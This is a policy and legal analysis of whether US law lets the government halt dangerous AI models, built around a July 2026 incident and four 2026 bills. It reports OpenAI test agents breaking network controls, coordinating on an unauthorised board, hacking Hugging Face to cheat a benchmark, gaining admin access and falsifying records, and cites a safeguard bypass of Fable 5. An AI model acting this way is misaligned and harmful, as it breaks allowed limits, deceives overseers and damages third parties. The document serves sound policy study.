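The more serious objection is that the reform would not cover most of the relevant powers. Lee's bill exempted emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, and most declared emergencies rely on IEEPA. Without the exemption, Congress would have to vote on several dozen emergencies a year, and it would probably approve them in bundles with little debate.

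The bill also covers only powers that depend on a declaration. A President who wanted to avoid the 30-day limit could use a power that needs no declaration, such as Title I of the DPA or the export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market in June.

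## Which existing triggers would the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents have met?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another American company, Hugging Face. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone, and no foreign government took part. The attack met a few of the triggers in existing law, but these triggers would mostly have let the government obtain goods and services. None clearly let it order OpenAI to stop running the model responsible.

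### The attack and the response

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. It had turned off some of the safeguards used on its public models to measure the agents' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and network controls were supposed to keep all of them off the public internet. Some tasks may have had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

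The agents held these discussions on a message board they had set up without permission. About 1,200 of them used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. The investigation, by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, did not examine how OpenAI contained the incident, so information about the containment comes mostly from OpenAI.

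The agents reached the internet on July 8 and entered Hugging Face's internal systems on Saturday, July 11. In its technical report, OpenAI estimates that they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13, which is roughly one every 22 seconds.

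Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI didn't know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on July 20 the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

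Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI had failed to act on. On June 27, for example, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI acted faster from July 20, when it blocked the test. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and on July 29 it shut down one last related version.

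### Three versions of the event

The results depend on what the developer does and where the model runs:

- **Version A** is the event as it happened. OpenAI discovers what its agents have done and contains them.
- **Version B** is invented. OpenAI learns that its agents are attacking other companies and refuses to stop them.
- **Version C** is also invented. The agents copy their model to rented servers in other countries and keep attacking American companies from there. OpenAI cooperates and shuts down everything it controls, but it cannot switch off the copies. The servers' owners do not know what they are hosting.

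In the table, "Iran" marks a result that depends on the fighting with Iran, which was under way in July, rather than on the attack itself.

| Power | Words that decide it | A: contained | B: refusal | C: copies abroad | What the government would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime laws (Title 10, Trading with the Enemy Act) | "time of war" | Arguable (Iran) | Arguable (Iran) | Arguable (Iran) | Possession of transport or foreign-held property; direction of suppliers, and their plants if they refuse |
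| IEEPA confiscation | Foreigners who "planned, authorized, aided, or engaged in" hostilities | Not met for OpenAI | Not met for OpenAI | Not met for OpenAI | Ownership of those foreigners' property |
| National emergency declaration | None; the Act does not define an emergency | Met | Met | Met | Nothing by itself |
| IEEPA blocking | Threat from "in whole or substantial part outside the United States" | Not met | Not met | Arguable | Freezes and direction, over foreign-held property |
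| Section 706, radio | "public peril" or "other national emergency" | Met | Met | Met | A halt to radio stations, or possession of them |
| Section 706, wire | "threat of war" | Arguable (Iran) | Arguable (Iran) | Arguable (Iran) | A halt to network connections, or possession of them |
| Selective Service Act, Section 18 | Owner "refuses or fails" to supply "articles or materials" | Not met | Not met | Not met | Possession of a plant, to produce goods |
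| DPA priority order | "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Met | Met | Met | Direction to supply something first |
| DPA allocation order, used as a ban | Power to allocate "facilities" | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, in the US only | Possibly a halt |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | "adversary" | Not met | Not met | Not met | Exclusion from defense contracts |
| Export-control letter | "export" | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, and strongest here | A halt to transfers abroad and to foreigners' access |
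| Nuclear, financial and electricity laws | A nuclear license, a "financial company", an electricity emergency | Not met | Not met | Not met | Possession or direction, within that industry |

### What the war with Iran adds

The attack by itself met none of the war triggers. IEEPA's armed-hostilities trigger requires fighting by the United States or an attack by foreigners, and the agents were neither foreign nationals nor acting for any. The fighting with Iran met the first condition, but the government still couldn't have used the trigger against OpenAI, because the company isn't foreign and had no part in that fighting.

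Among the emergency laws, the wire power in Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to a halt power. In version B, the President could proclaim a threat of war with Iran and then close the cables that connect OpenAI's research machines to the internet. This would protect other companies from the agents, but the agents would keep running inside the building, and any other customers on the same cables would also be cut off. In version C, a government department could take over network equipment in the United States and block traffic from the foreign servers, although the copies might move to other servers within hours.

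Both uses depend on a coincidence of timing, because the President would have had a much weaker basis for proclaiming a threat of war if the same attack had happened in January 2026, before the strikes on Iran began.

### A refusal to stop is not a refused order

Version B would not meet the order-refusal trigger, even though OpenAI would be defying the government. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act requires that the company have failed to deliver "articles or materials" that the government had ordered, whereas OpenAI would be refusing to stop an activity. Ordering a copy of the model would not help, since OpenAI could deliver it and leave its own agents running.

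The condition for a priority order under Title I of the DPA is much easier to meet. In version A, the President could have decided that investigating the attack would promote national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. When Hugging Face sent records of the attack to leading commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. The government might have used a priority order to make an American developer give investigators a model that accepted such material. The developer could have objected that it did not sell an unfiltered version, but switching off a filter changes a product less than retraining the model does.

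In version B the government would want OpenAI to do less, and Title I is ill suited to that. Most of the past uses of the Defense Production Act listed in the Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) were meant to obtain supplies. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used the law to keep gas and electricity flowing to California utilities, the government used it to send food and bottled water to Puerto Rico after a hurricane in 2017, and Biden used it to speed up production of baby formula in 2022. Biden's 2023 AI order was an exception, but it used the law to obtain safety test results and other information from AI companies, not to stop their work.

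Government lawyers could try to describe the shutdown as a service, since Title I covers services and security firms sell the work of finding and removing intruders from a network. That description would fit an order requiring OpenAI to help clean up Hugging Face's servers fairly well, but it wouldn't fit an order to stop using its own model, because OpenAI would have nothing to deliver to a customer. A court would probably treat the second order as a ban rather than a purchase.

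The allocations power is the stronger basis for a halt, but mainly when the government needs the machines for something else. The government would have had trouble showing that need here, because Hugging Face used its own infrastructure to analyze the attack and did in hours what would usually take days.

The mismatch is smaller in version C. Nobody could order the foreign copies to stop, so the government would need detection tools, computing power and expert help to defend the companies under attack. Title I lets it obtain all of these quickly.

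#### Ordinary criminal law

In version B, a search warrant might do more than any of the takeover laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorization. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI had found out about the attack and let it continue, prosecutors could have shown much more easily that the company intended it.

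A judge could then authorize the FBI to seize the machines involved as evidence. The 1986 Act also lets a victim sue for an injunction. But these remedies depend on the break-in. If OpenAI disconnected the agents from the internet and kept training the model, the crime would be over, but the model might still be dangerous. *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* (Varona, 2026) reports that a bill introduced on July 23 in response to the attack would fill that gap by giving the federal government the power to shut down risky AI systems.

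### Dangerous, but in the wrong industry

None of the three laws triggered by danger at home would have applied to OpenAI, however dangerous its agents were, because each covers only a particular kind of business. OpenAI does not hold a nuclear license, and it earns its money from technology, not finance. These laws still seem to match the July attack most closely, because they do not require an enemy.

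The electricity law could apply to version C if the copies attacked power plants and caused a shortage, but it would not affect OpenAI or the foreign servers.

### What foreign servers change

#### IEEPA

Versions A and B fail IEEPA's foreign-source test because the agents worked from OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four unnamed regions. Some of the damage may therefore have occurred abroad, but that would not make the source of the threat foreign.

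The government has a reasonable argument in version C, because once OpenAI has shut down its own copies, all the remaining attacks come from abroad, and the President could declare an emergency over them. Opponents would reply that an American company created the model and that moving software to another country does not change where the threat came from. Both readings of "source" are plausible. A court would probably defer to the President on where the copies were running, but less on what the statute means.

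If the argument succeeded, the President could act against foreigners whose property or services kept the copies running. For example, he could:

- freeze the American assets of a foreign server company that ignored a warning;
- forbid American companies to pay it or do business with it;
- make an American cloud company close a foreign customer's account that the agents had taken over.

IEEPA also allows a temporary freeze during an investigation, so officials would not have to prove first that a server company was responsible. They could act under the existing cyber emergency without a new declaration, but only against foreign persons they found responsible. That order would be hard to apply to a server owner who knew nothing about the attack.

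The President would gain far less power over OpenAI. He could restrict its dealings with foreigners and freeze foreign investors' shares in it. An order to stop training in the United States would be harder to justify. It would address the threat he had declared, because it could prevent more copies from escaping, but foreigners do not gain an interest in an American company's data center merely because a copy of a model has left it.

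The President's argument that the threat is foreign is also strongest after OpenAI has shut down everything in the United States, when he would have little reason to control the company.

#### Export controls

The June order against Anthropic is the obvious precedent for a quick halt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited both the rule on military-intelligence uses and a power in the 2018 export law to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second seems easier to apply to a model that has just broken into a company because it does not require a link to a foreign intelligence service, though Commerce would still need an export to control.

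The June order was weak on this point because Anthropic's customers used its models over the internet, and Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its authority. Version C avoids this problem because a complete copy of the model crosses the border. According to Just Security, Commerce has fairly regularly used similar letters to restrict chip shipments to China. Sending a model's file abroad is much closer to a shipment than answering a question online is.

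The letter would still do little about the copies that had already left. It would require OpenAI to get a license before any further transfer, but in version C OpenAI never decided to make the first one. The United States also asserts authority over what foreigners do with controlled items abroad, but it would need other governments to help enforce its export rules there.

In versions A and B, a letter naming the research model would probably achieve less than the letter to Anthropic did. Few OpenAI employees used the model, so the company, unlike Anthropic, could check each user's nationality and let the Americans keep using it.

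Commerce would have more leverage if it also named GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a smaller part in the attack and was on sale to the public. OpenAI might then have to withdraw a valuable product, as Anthropic did, and could agree to stop the research model in exchange for permission to sell the public one again. Anthropic made a similar deal. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce wrote in its letter lifting the controls that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Such a deal could produce the halt that the law doesn't clearly authorize, but it would depend on how much the developer wanted to keep selling its public models.

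### Could the government have acted in time?

Some of these powers are fast enough to matter in an attack that lasts a few days:

- **Export controls:** Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and disabled its models that evening. The government reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes.
- **DPA:** The President can place an order on the day he decides it is needed.
- **Emergency declarations, IEEPA and Section 706:** The President can sign a declaration and an order using it on the same day.
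- **Section 18:** The government can seize a plant within a day of placing a small order. For an order above $25 million placed on July 20, the 60-day wait would have lasted until at least September 18, and longer because of the congressional recess.

An export letter with a 90-minute deadline would have been quick enough to interrupt the agents' 13-hour spread through Hugging Face's servers. The other immediate orders might also have been quick enough if officials had written them in advance. But officials could not have known which company to address, because the companies did not connect the attack to OpenAI until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

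Government testing might not have given an earlier warning. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model, and developers have less reason to submit such a model for testing before using it internally.

A halt order on July 20 would still have had a purpose, because agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters the day before. But the order would have been hard to write. The research model had done most of the damage at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol had helped, and on July 19 a third model had used access that earlier agents left behind. An order naming only the research model would have missed the other two. OpenAI also could not have complied fully within 90 minutes, because it was trying to shut down the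 research model's whole family and did not find the last version until July 29.

Officials would also have had trouble checking what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of falsified actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 agents' records. The falsifications they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed larger ones. They had six days at OpenAI and the company's cooperation, and the government could not count on either in version B.

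## What triggers do the AI bills of 2026 propose?

In July, no law clearly allowed the government to make OpenAI stop running its agents. Four proposals from 2026 would let the government halt a dangerous AI model. Two are House bills, one is a draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress, and one is a draft by three senators. None appears to let the government seize a company, and none had become law by early December.

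Neither draft is public, so the last two columns of the table rest on press reports.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering harm | Loss of control or concealment, even without harm; or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | Catastrophic risk, with no reported figure |
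| Likelihood and timing | The incident has already happened | "Foreseeable and material", and "present or impending" | Foreseeable and imminent | Not reported |
| Who makes the finding | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department, then a judge | Not reported |
| Who issues the order | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal district judge in Washington | Not reported |
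| How long it lasts | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Not reported | Not reported |
| How a company challenges it | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court in Washington | Hearing at Commerce; then the federal district court in Washington | In court, since a judge must issue the order | In federal court |
| Type of power | Halt | Halt | Halt | Halt, by blocking a release |

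### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to use that ability if he or she determined that a "covered incident has occurred". The Secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

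An incident qualifies if an AI system does any of the following:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and so causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

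Only the second item requires harm. That lets the government act on an early warning but also makes the trigger very easy to meet. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its program appear to work is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a court would probably not let the Secretary shut down a whole product over a deleted test.

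The bill would let the Secretary act only after an incident has happened. The announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a broader power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, if tests showed that a new model could design a deadly virus, the Secretary could not use this power to stop its release.

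An order would have no expiry date, and the bill doesn't specify when the Secretary must lift it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

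The bill applies only to companies that offer their AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but no customers would be exempt, no matter how badly the model behaved.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This emergency power would cover any developer, whatever its revenue, that had trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill's main sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

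The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
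- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" could matter a good deal. If a model's agents stole $5 million from each of a thousand companies, the losses would total $5 billion, but the developer could argue that the thefts were a thousand separate incidents.

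#### What has to be imminent?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be far off. For example, a model that could help a terrorist build a weapon next year presents a foreseeable risk today. On that reading, the word "imminent" hardly limits the Commerce Secretary.

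A developer would argue that the disaster must be close, because Congress must have meant something by the word and the section's heading refers to "emergency orders". The government could cite the Campbell coal plant case, in which the D.C. Circuit accepted that a distant harm can be an emergency if the time to prevent it is now. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating which meaning it intends.

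#### From provisional order to court

The Commerce Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days, and he could not issue another against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

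The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce would have to hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the developer would not yet have an independent judge.

After that, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons. He could renew it any number of times, as long as he made a new finding based on current facts each time. The Energy Secretary kept the Campbell plant open through similar renewals. The FRONTIER Act has some extra protections against repeated renewal. The Commerce Secretary would have to publish final orders and renewals, state in each order what would end it, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

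A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. Judges could overturn the order if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious", or otherwise unlawful. Before a final order, they could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Commerce Department's halt of Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days. Under this bill, a provisional order of that length could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence.

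#### The only route to a halt

The FRONTIER Act would also bar the President and every federal agency from restricting a frontier model by any other means because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block such a restriction. Without this prohibition, a President might justify seizing a data center by arguing that Congress has never prescribed a procedure for an AI crisis. The Act would weaken that argument. In Jackson's terms, a President who ignored the procedure would be acting in the category where presidential power is weakest, rather than in the zone of twilight.

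This rule has a gap because whether it applies depends on the reason for the restriction. If the Commerce Department cut off foreign users to keep a model away from foreign spies, it could say that the rule did not apply because the department was not acting on an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to avoid the bill's hearings and deadlines would therefore have a reason to understate the danger or its urgency.

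### Anthropic's draft and the 50-person threshold

Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

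This trigger can be met before anyone has died, because the government would have to prove what a model was likely to do next. The headline of Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* might suggest otherwise. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* points out that no recent AI incident has caused casualties or damage on this scale, but that does not show that the trigger would have been unmet.

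The three causes leave out some obvious dangers. A model about to help someone release nerve gas would meet the FRONTIER Act's trigger, but apparently not this one, because nerve gas is a chemical weapon. The draft also seems narrower than Anthropic's own policy paper of June 10. Quartz (2026) reported that the paper listed four kinds of catastrophic risk, including AI systems that speed up the development of more powerful AI.

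#### What the threshold does in California

The figures come from SB 53, a 2025 California law. The FRONTIER Act later adopted nearly the same wording to define catastrophic risk, but SB 53 uses the definition for a different purpose. While the bill was still pending, *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) reported that it was meant to require public safety plans, disclosure of risks and protection for whistleblowers. Large developers have to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the law does not let California halt a model.

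A high threshold makes sense for that purpose because companies don't have to write safety plans for every minor fault. They must plan for a disaster even if it is years away, and nobody has to prove that one is about to happen.

Anthropic's draft would use the same figures to determine when the government may act. Suppose Commerce had strong evidence that a model was about to shut down a hospital network and kill 40 people. Under SB 53, the developer would still have to plan for attacks of that kind, because a similar one could easily kill more than 50. Under the draft, Commerce could not get the model halted unless it showed that the likely deaths or damage exceeded the threshold. Commerce might have to argue over casualty estimates as the attack began.

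Anthropic's draft forbids other agencies to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, apparently for any reason. The government might still be able to get a warrant to seize computers as evidence of a crime, but a developer could argue that the seizure amounted to a suspension. The FRONTIER Act has the same 50-person threshold as the draft, but it excludes other powers only when the government is acting on an imminent catastrophic risk.

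*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that US bills generally set thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion. The Kill Switch Act's thresholds are much lower, at 10 deaths and $100 million.

#### Why a judge would issue the order

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington before it could halt a model. Independent evaluators would examine the largest developers' models and tell Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a listed kind.

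Requiring a judge's approval would protect a company from an official with a grudge. Anthropic has reason to want this, since a federal judge found it likely that the government had punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon. The requirement would also mean that a judge had examined the evidence before a company lost its customers, which the FRONTIER Act does not guarantee.

Waiting for a judge's ruling would delay the government, though perhaps not by much. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours under their ordinary rules. But the press accounts mention no deadline for a ruling, whereas under Dodd-Frank the government's petition is granted automatically if the judge hasn't ruled within 24 hours. Without a deadline, a careful judge might spend several days on the evidence while the danger grew.

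#### Anthropic's defense and its critics

Anthropic says the draft bill puts the proposals it has made publicly since June into legal language, and calls them "sensible policies". Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommended SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because it matched existing state law. The company told Reuters that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and require testing and independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock, who writes on AI law, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. He also said Anthropic had done more than other frontier developers.

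The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic would be subject to its own draft. Anthropic published its framework two days before the June order, so it was not requesting a blocking power in reaction to losing its own models. Still, the draft would have ruled out that order, because Commerce would have had to ask a federal judge to suspend the models. A company can propose good policy for selfish reasons, and a ban on improvised halts would protect Anthropic's competitors too. Such a high threshold is harder to defend on those grounds, because requiring a judge's approval would already protect companies from a halt for improper reasons.

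Encode, the advocacy group where Nathan Calvin is general counsel, helped sponsor SB 53 in California. It wants a much stronger federal law than Anthropic's draft. In September it joined other groups in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, and to require independent evaluation before a company uses a model, even internally.

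The letter came out a month before the press reported on Anthropic's draft, but the signatories' objection applies to any law that relies mainly on an emergency halt. If the government can step in only when disaster is close, the developer decides what is safe until then. Anthropic could answer that its draft also requires testing and safety plans. The signatories would want to know who sets the standard for passing the tests. Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

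They also asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. In June, the company had said Congress should override such rules only if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

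### The Senate draft

Three senators have been negotiating another bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block the release of certain advanced models judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or published a text.

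The draft would also give AI developers a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

This could lead to a different kind of trigger. If the senators made a failure of care a reason to block a release, the government would have to show only that the developer had skipped a test or ignored a warning, not predict a disaster. The company's own records could prove such a failure. But how careful a developer was doesn't determine whether its model is dangerous. The reports don't say whether the senators intend to connect the duty to the blocking power.

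### Would any of them have applied in July?

#### The Kill Switch Act

The attack looks like a loss-of-control scenario because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a structured test. The company said the attack "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

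The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's test environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the term covers a test even when it goes badly wrong. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, which may explain why the exclusion fits the attack so poorly. Congress could fix the exclusion by stating that it ends when a system leaves the test environment.

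The bill would not have made OpenAI report the incident in time, either. It gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it, and OpenAI found the connection to its agents on July 20. But the bill's requirement to maintain a working off switch might have helped, because OpenAI took until July 29 to find and shut down the last version of the research model.

#### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

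The agents were carrying out a cyberattack and had evaded OpenAI's controls, which fits the causes in both proposals. It is less clear whether more than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage was foreseeable. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test, which suggests the danger was limited. But many companies download software and models from Hugging Face, and agents with control of its servers could have spread harmful code to all of them.

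Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could probably have issued a provisional order on that reasoning, and the danger would have passed before any court could review the order. The order would automatically have covered modified versions of the research model. The case for an order would have been much stronger if OpenAI had refused to stop its agents.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge with information mostly from OpenAI. The judge might well have asked for evidence of a larger attack, and by the time investigators had that evidence, the attack might already have been under way.

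#### The Senate draft

A power to block releases would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. A duty of care would have been more useful. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after a monitoring tool detected agents probing the network in June, which would be fairly strong evidence that the company had not taken reasonable steps.

None of the four proposals would have done much about copies of the model on foreign servers, because a US shutdown order works only if the government can reach someone able to carry it out.

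### Imminent harm or dangerous capability?

A government that waits until harm is imminent has better evidence but less time to act. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can break into hospital networks without human help, and the developer plans to let anyone download it. No one has used it to attack a hospital, and perhaps no one plans to, so the government would struggle to prove that an attack was imminent. A month after publication it might have plenty of proof, but by then thousands of people could have copies.

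A capability trigger would let the government act when tests showed that a model could do certain dangerous things, such as attack a hospital network or guide an amateur through making a virus. The government would not have to predict when an attack would come or who would carry it out. Developers already run many of these tests, so the evidence could be ready before release.

But such evidence is weaker in several ways. A model that can do something dangerous in a laboratory may refuse to do it for the public. For example, OpenAI's July test ran without some safeguards, so its results would overstate the danger of a product that has them. A test can also miss a capability that users discover later. And if a capability is already widely available, halting one model that has it may achieve little.

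The June halt of Anthropic's models illustrates the last problem. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, the Atlantic Council reports. If they were right, the order took a useful tool away from cyber defenders while attackers still had several alternatives. A capability trigger would need to depend on how much a model adds to the dangers that already exist.

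Such a trigger also needs regular revision, because an ability that only the best model has one year may be common the next. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, since better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. Anthropic's framework acknowledges this and suggests that lawmakers may eventually want to use a capability threshold to decide which developers to cover. The FRONTIER Act would make the problem worse, because it lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

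A plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban "artificial superintelligence" permanently has the purest capability trigger of 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes their definition, which includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The government would not have to show that such a system threatened anyone, so the plan would take effect early. But the definition is very hard to apply, because computers already exceed people at arithmetic and chess, and the quoted wording leaves unclear how many abilities a system must match.

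The Kill Switch Act's warning signs are a third kind of evidence. When a model hides its actions from a monitor, officials have a specific event to investigate, possibly well before anyone is hurt. But these signs appear only when a model misbehaves, so they would not reveal one that follows a terrorist's instructions. To detect that danger, the government must either test what the model can do or wait for evidence of a plot.

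### The case for no new power

Donald Trump has said that the government needs no law of this kind. His most substantial reason is competition with China. He told technology executives in September that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted it to stay ahead, according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). A halt delays a developer, and a Chinese competitor would not have to stop. This is a strong argument against a trigger that officials could meet every few months, but a weak one against a power they could use only in a rare emergency, because an American model that had escaped its developer's control would not help the United States compete with China.

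He has also argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for such regulation. Established companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, so the question is a fair reason to read Anthropic's draft skeptically, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. The four proposals do not depend on the idea that AI will destroy the world, which Trump calls a "hoax". Their triggers include much smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that kills 51 people.

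His last argument is that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A President may well persuade a company to stop, but the law does not clearly allow him to force one that refuses. Trump's administration ran into this problem in June. On June 2 he ordered agencies to set up a system for companies to share new models with the government voluntarily. Ten days later Commerce used export controls against Anthropic, a step that a senior official described as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials evidently wanted the power to halt a model, and they used a law that was not written for that purpose.

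A better argument for leaving the law unchanged is that OpenAI stopped its own agents in July once it knew what they were doing. Companies have good commercial and legal reasons to contain such an attack, and a government order might only have distracted the engineers. But this argument assumes that the developer will notice the problem and want to fix it, and an emergency power matters mainly when one of those assumptions is false.

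### Prospects in the next Congress

The two House bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Anthropic's bill was still "an early, private draft" in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

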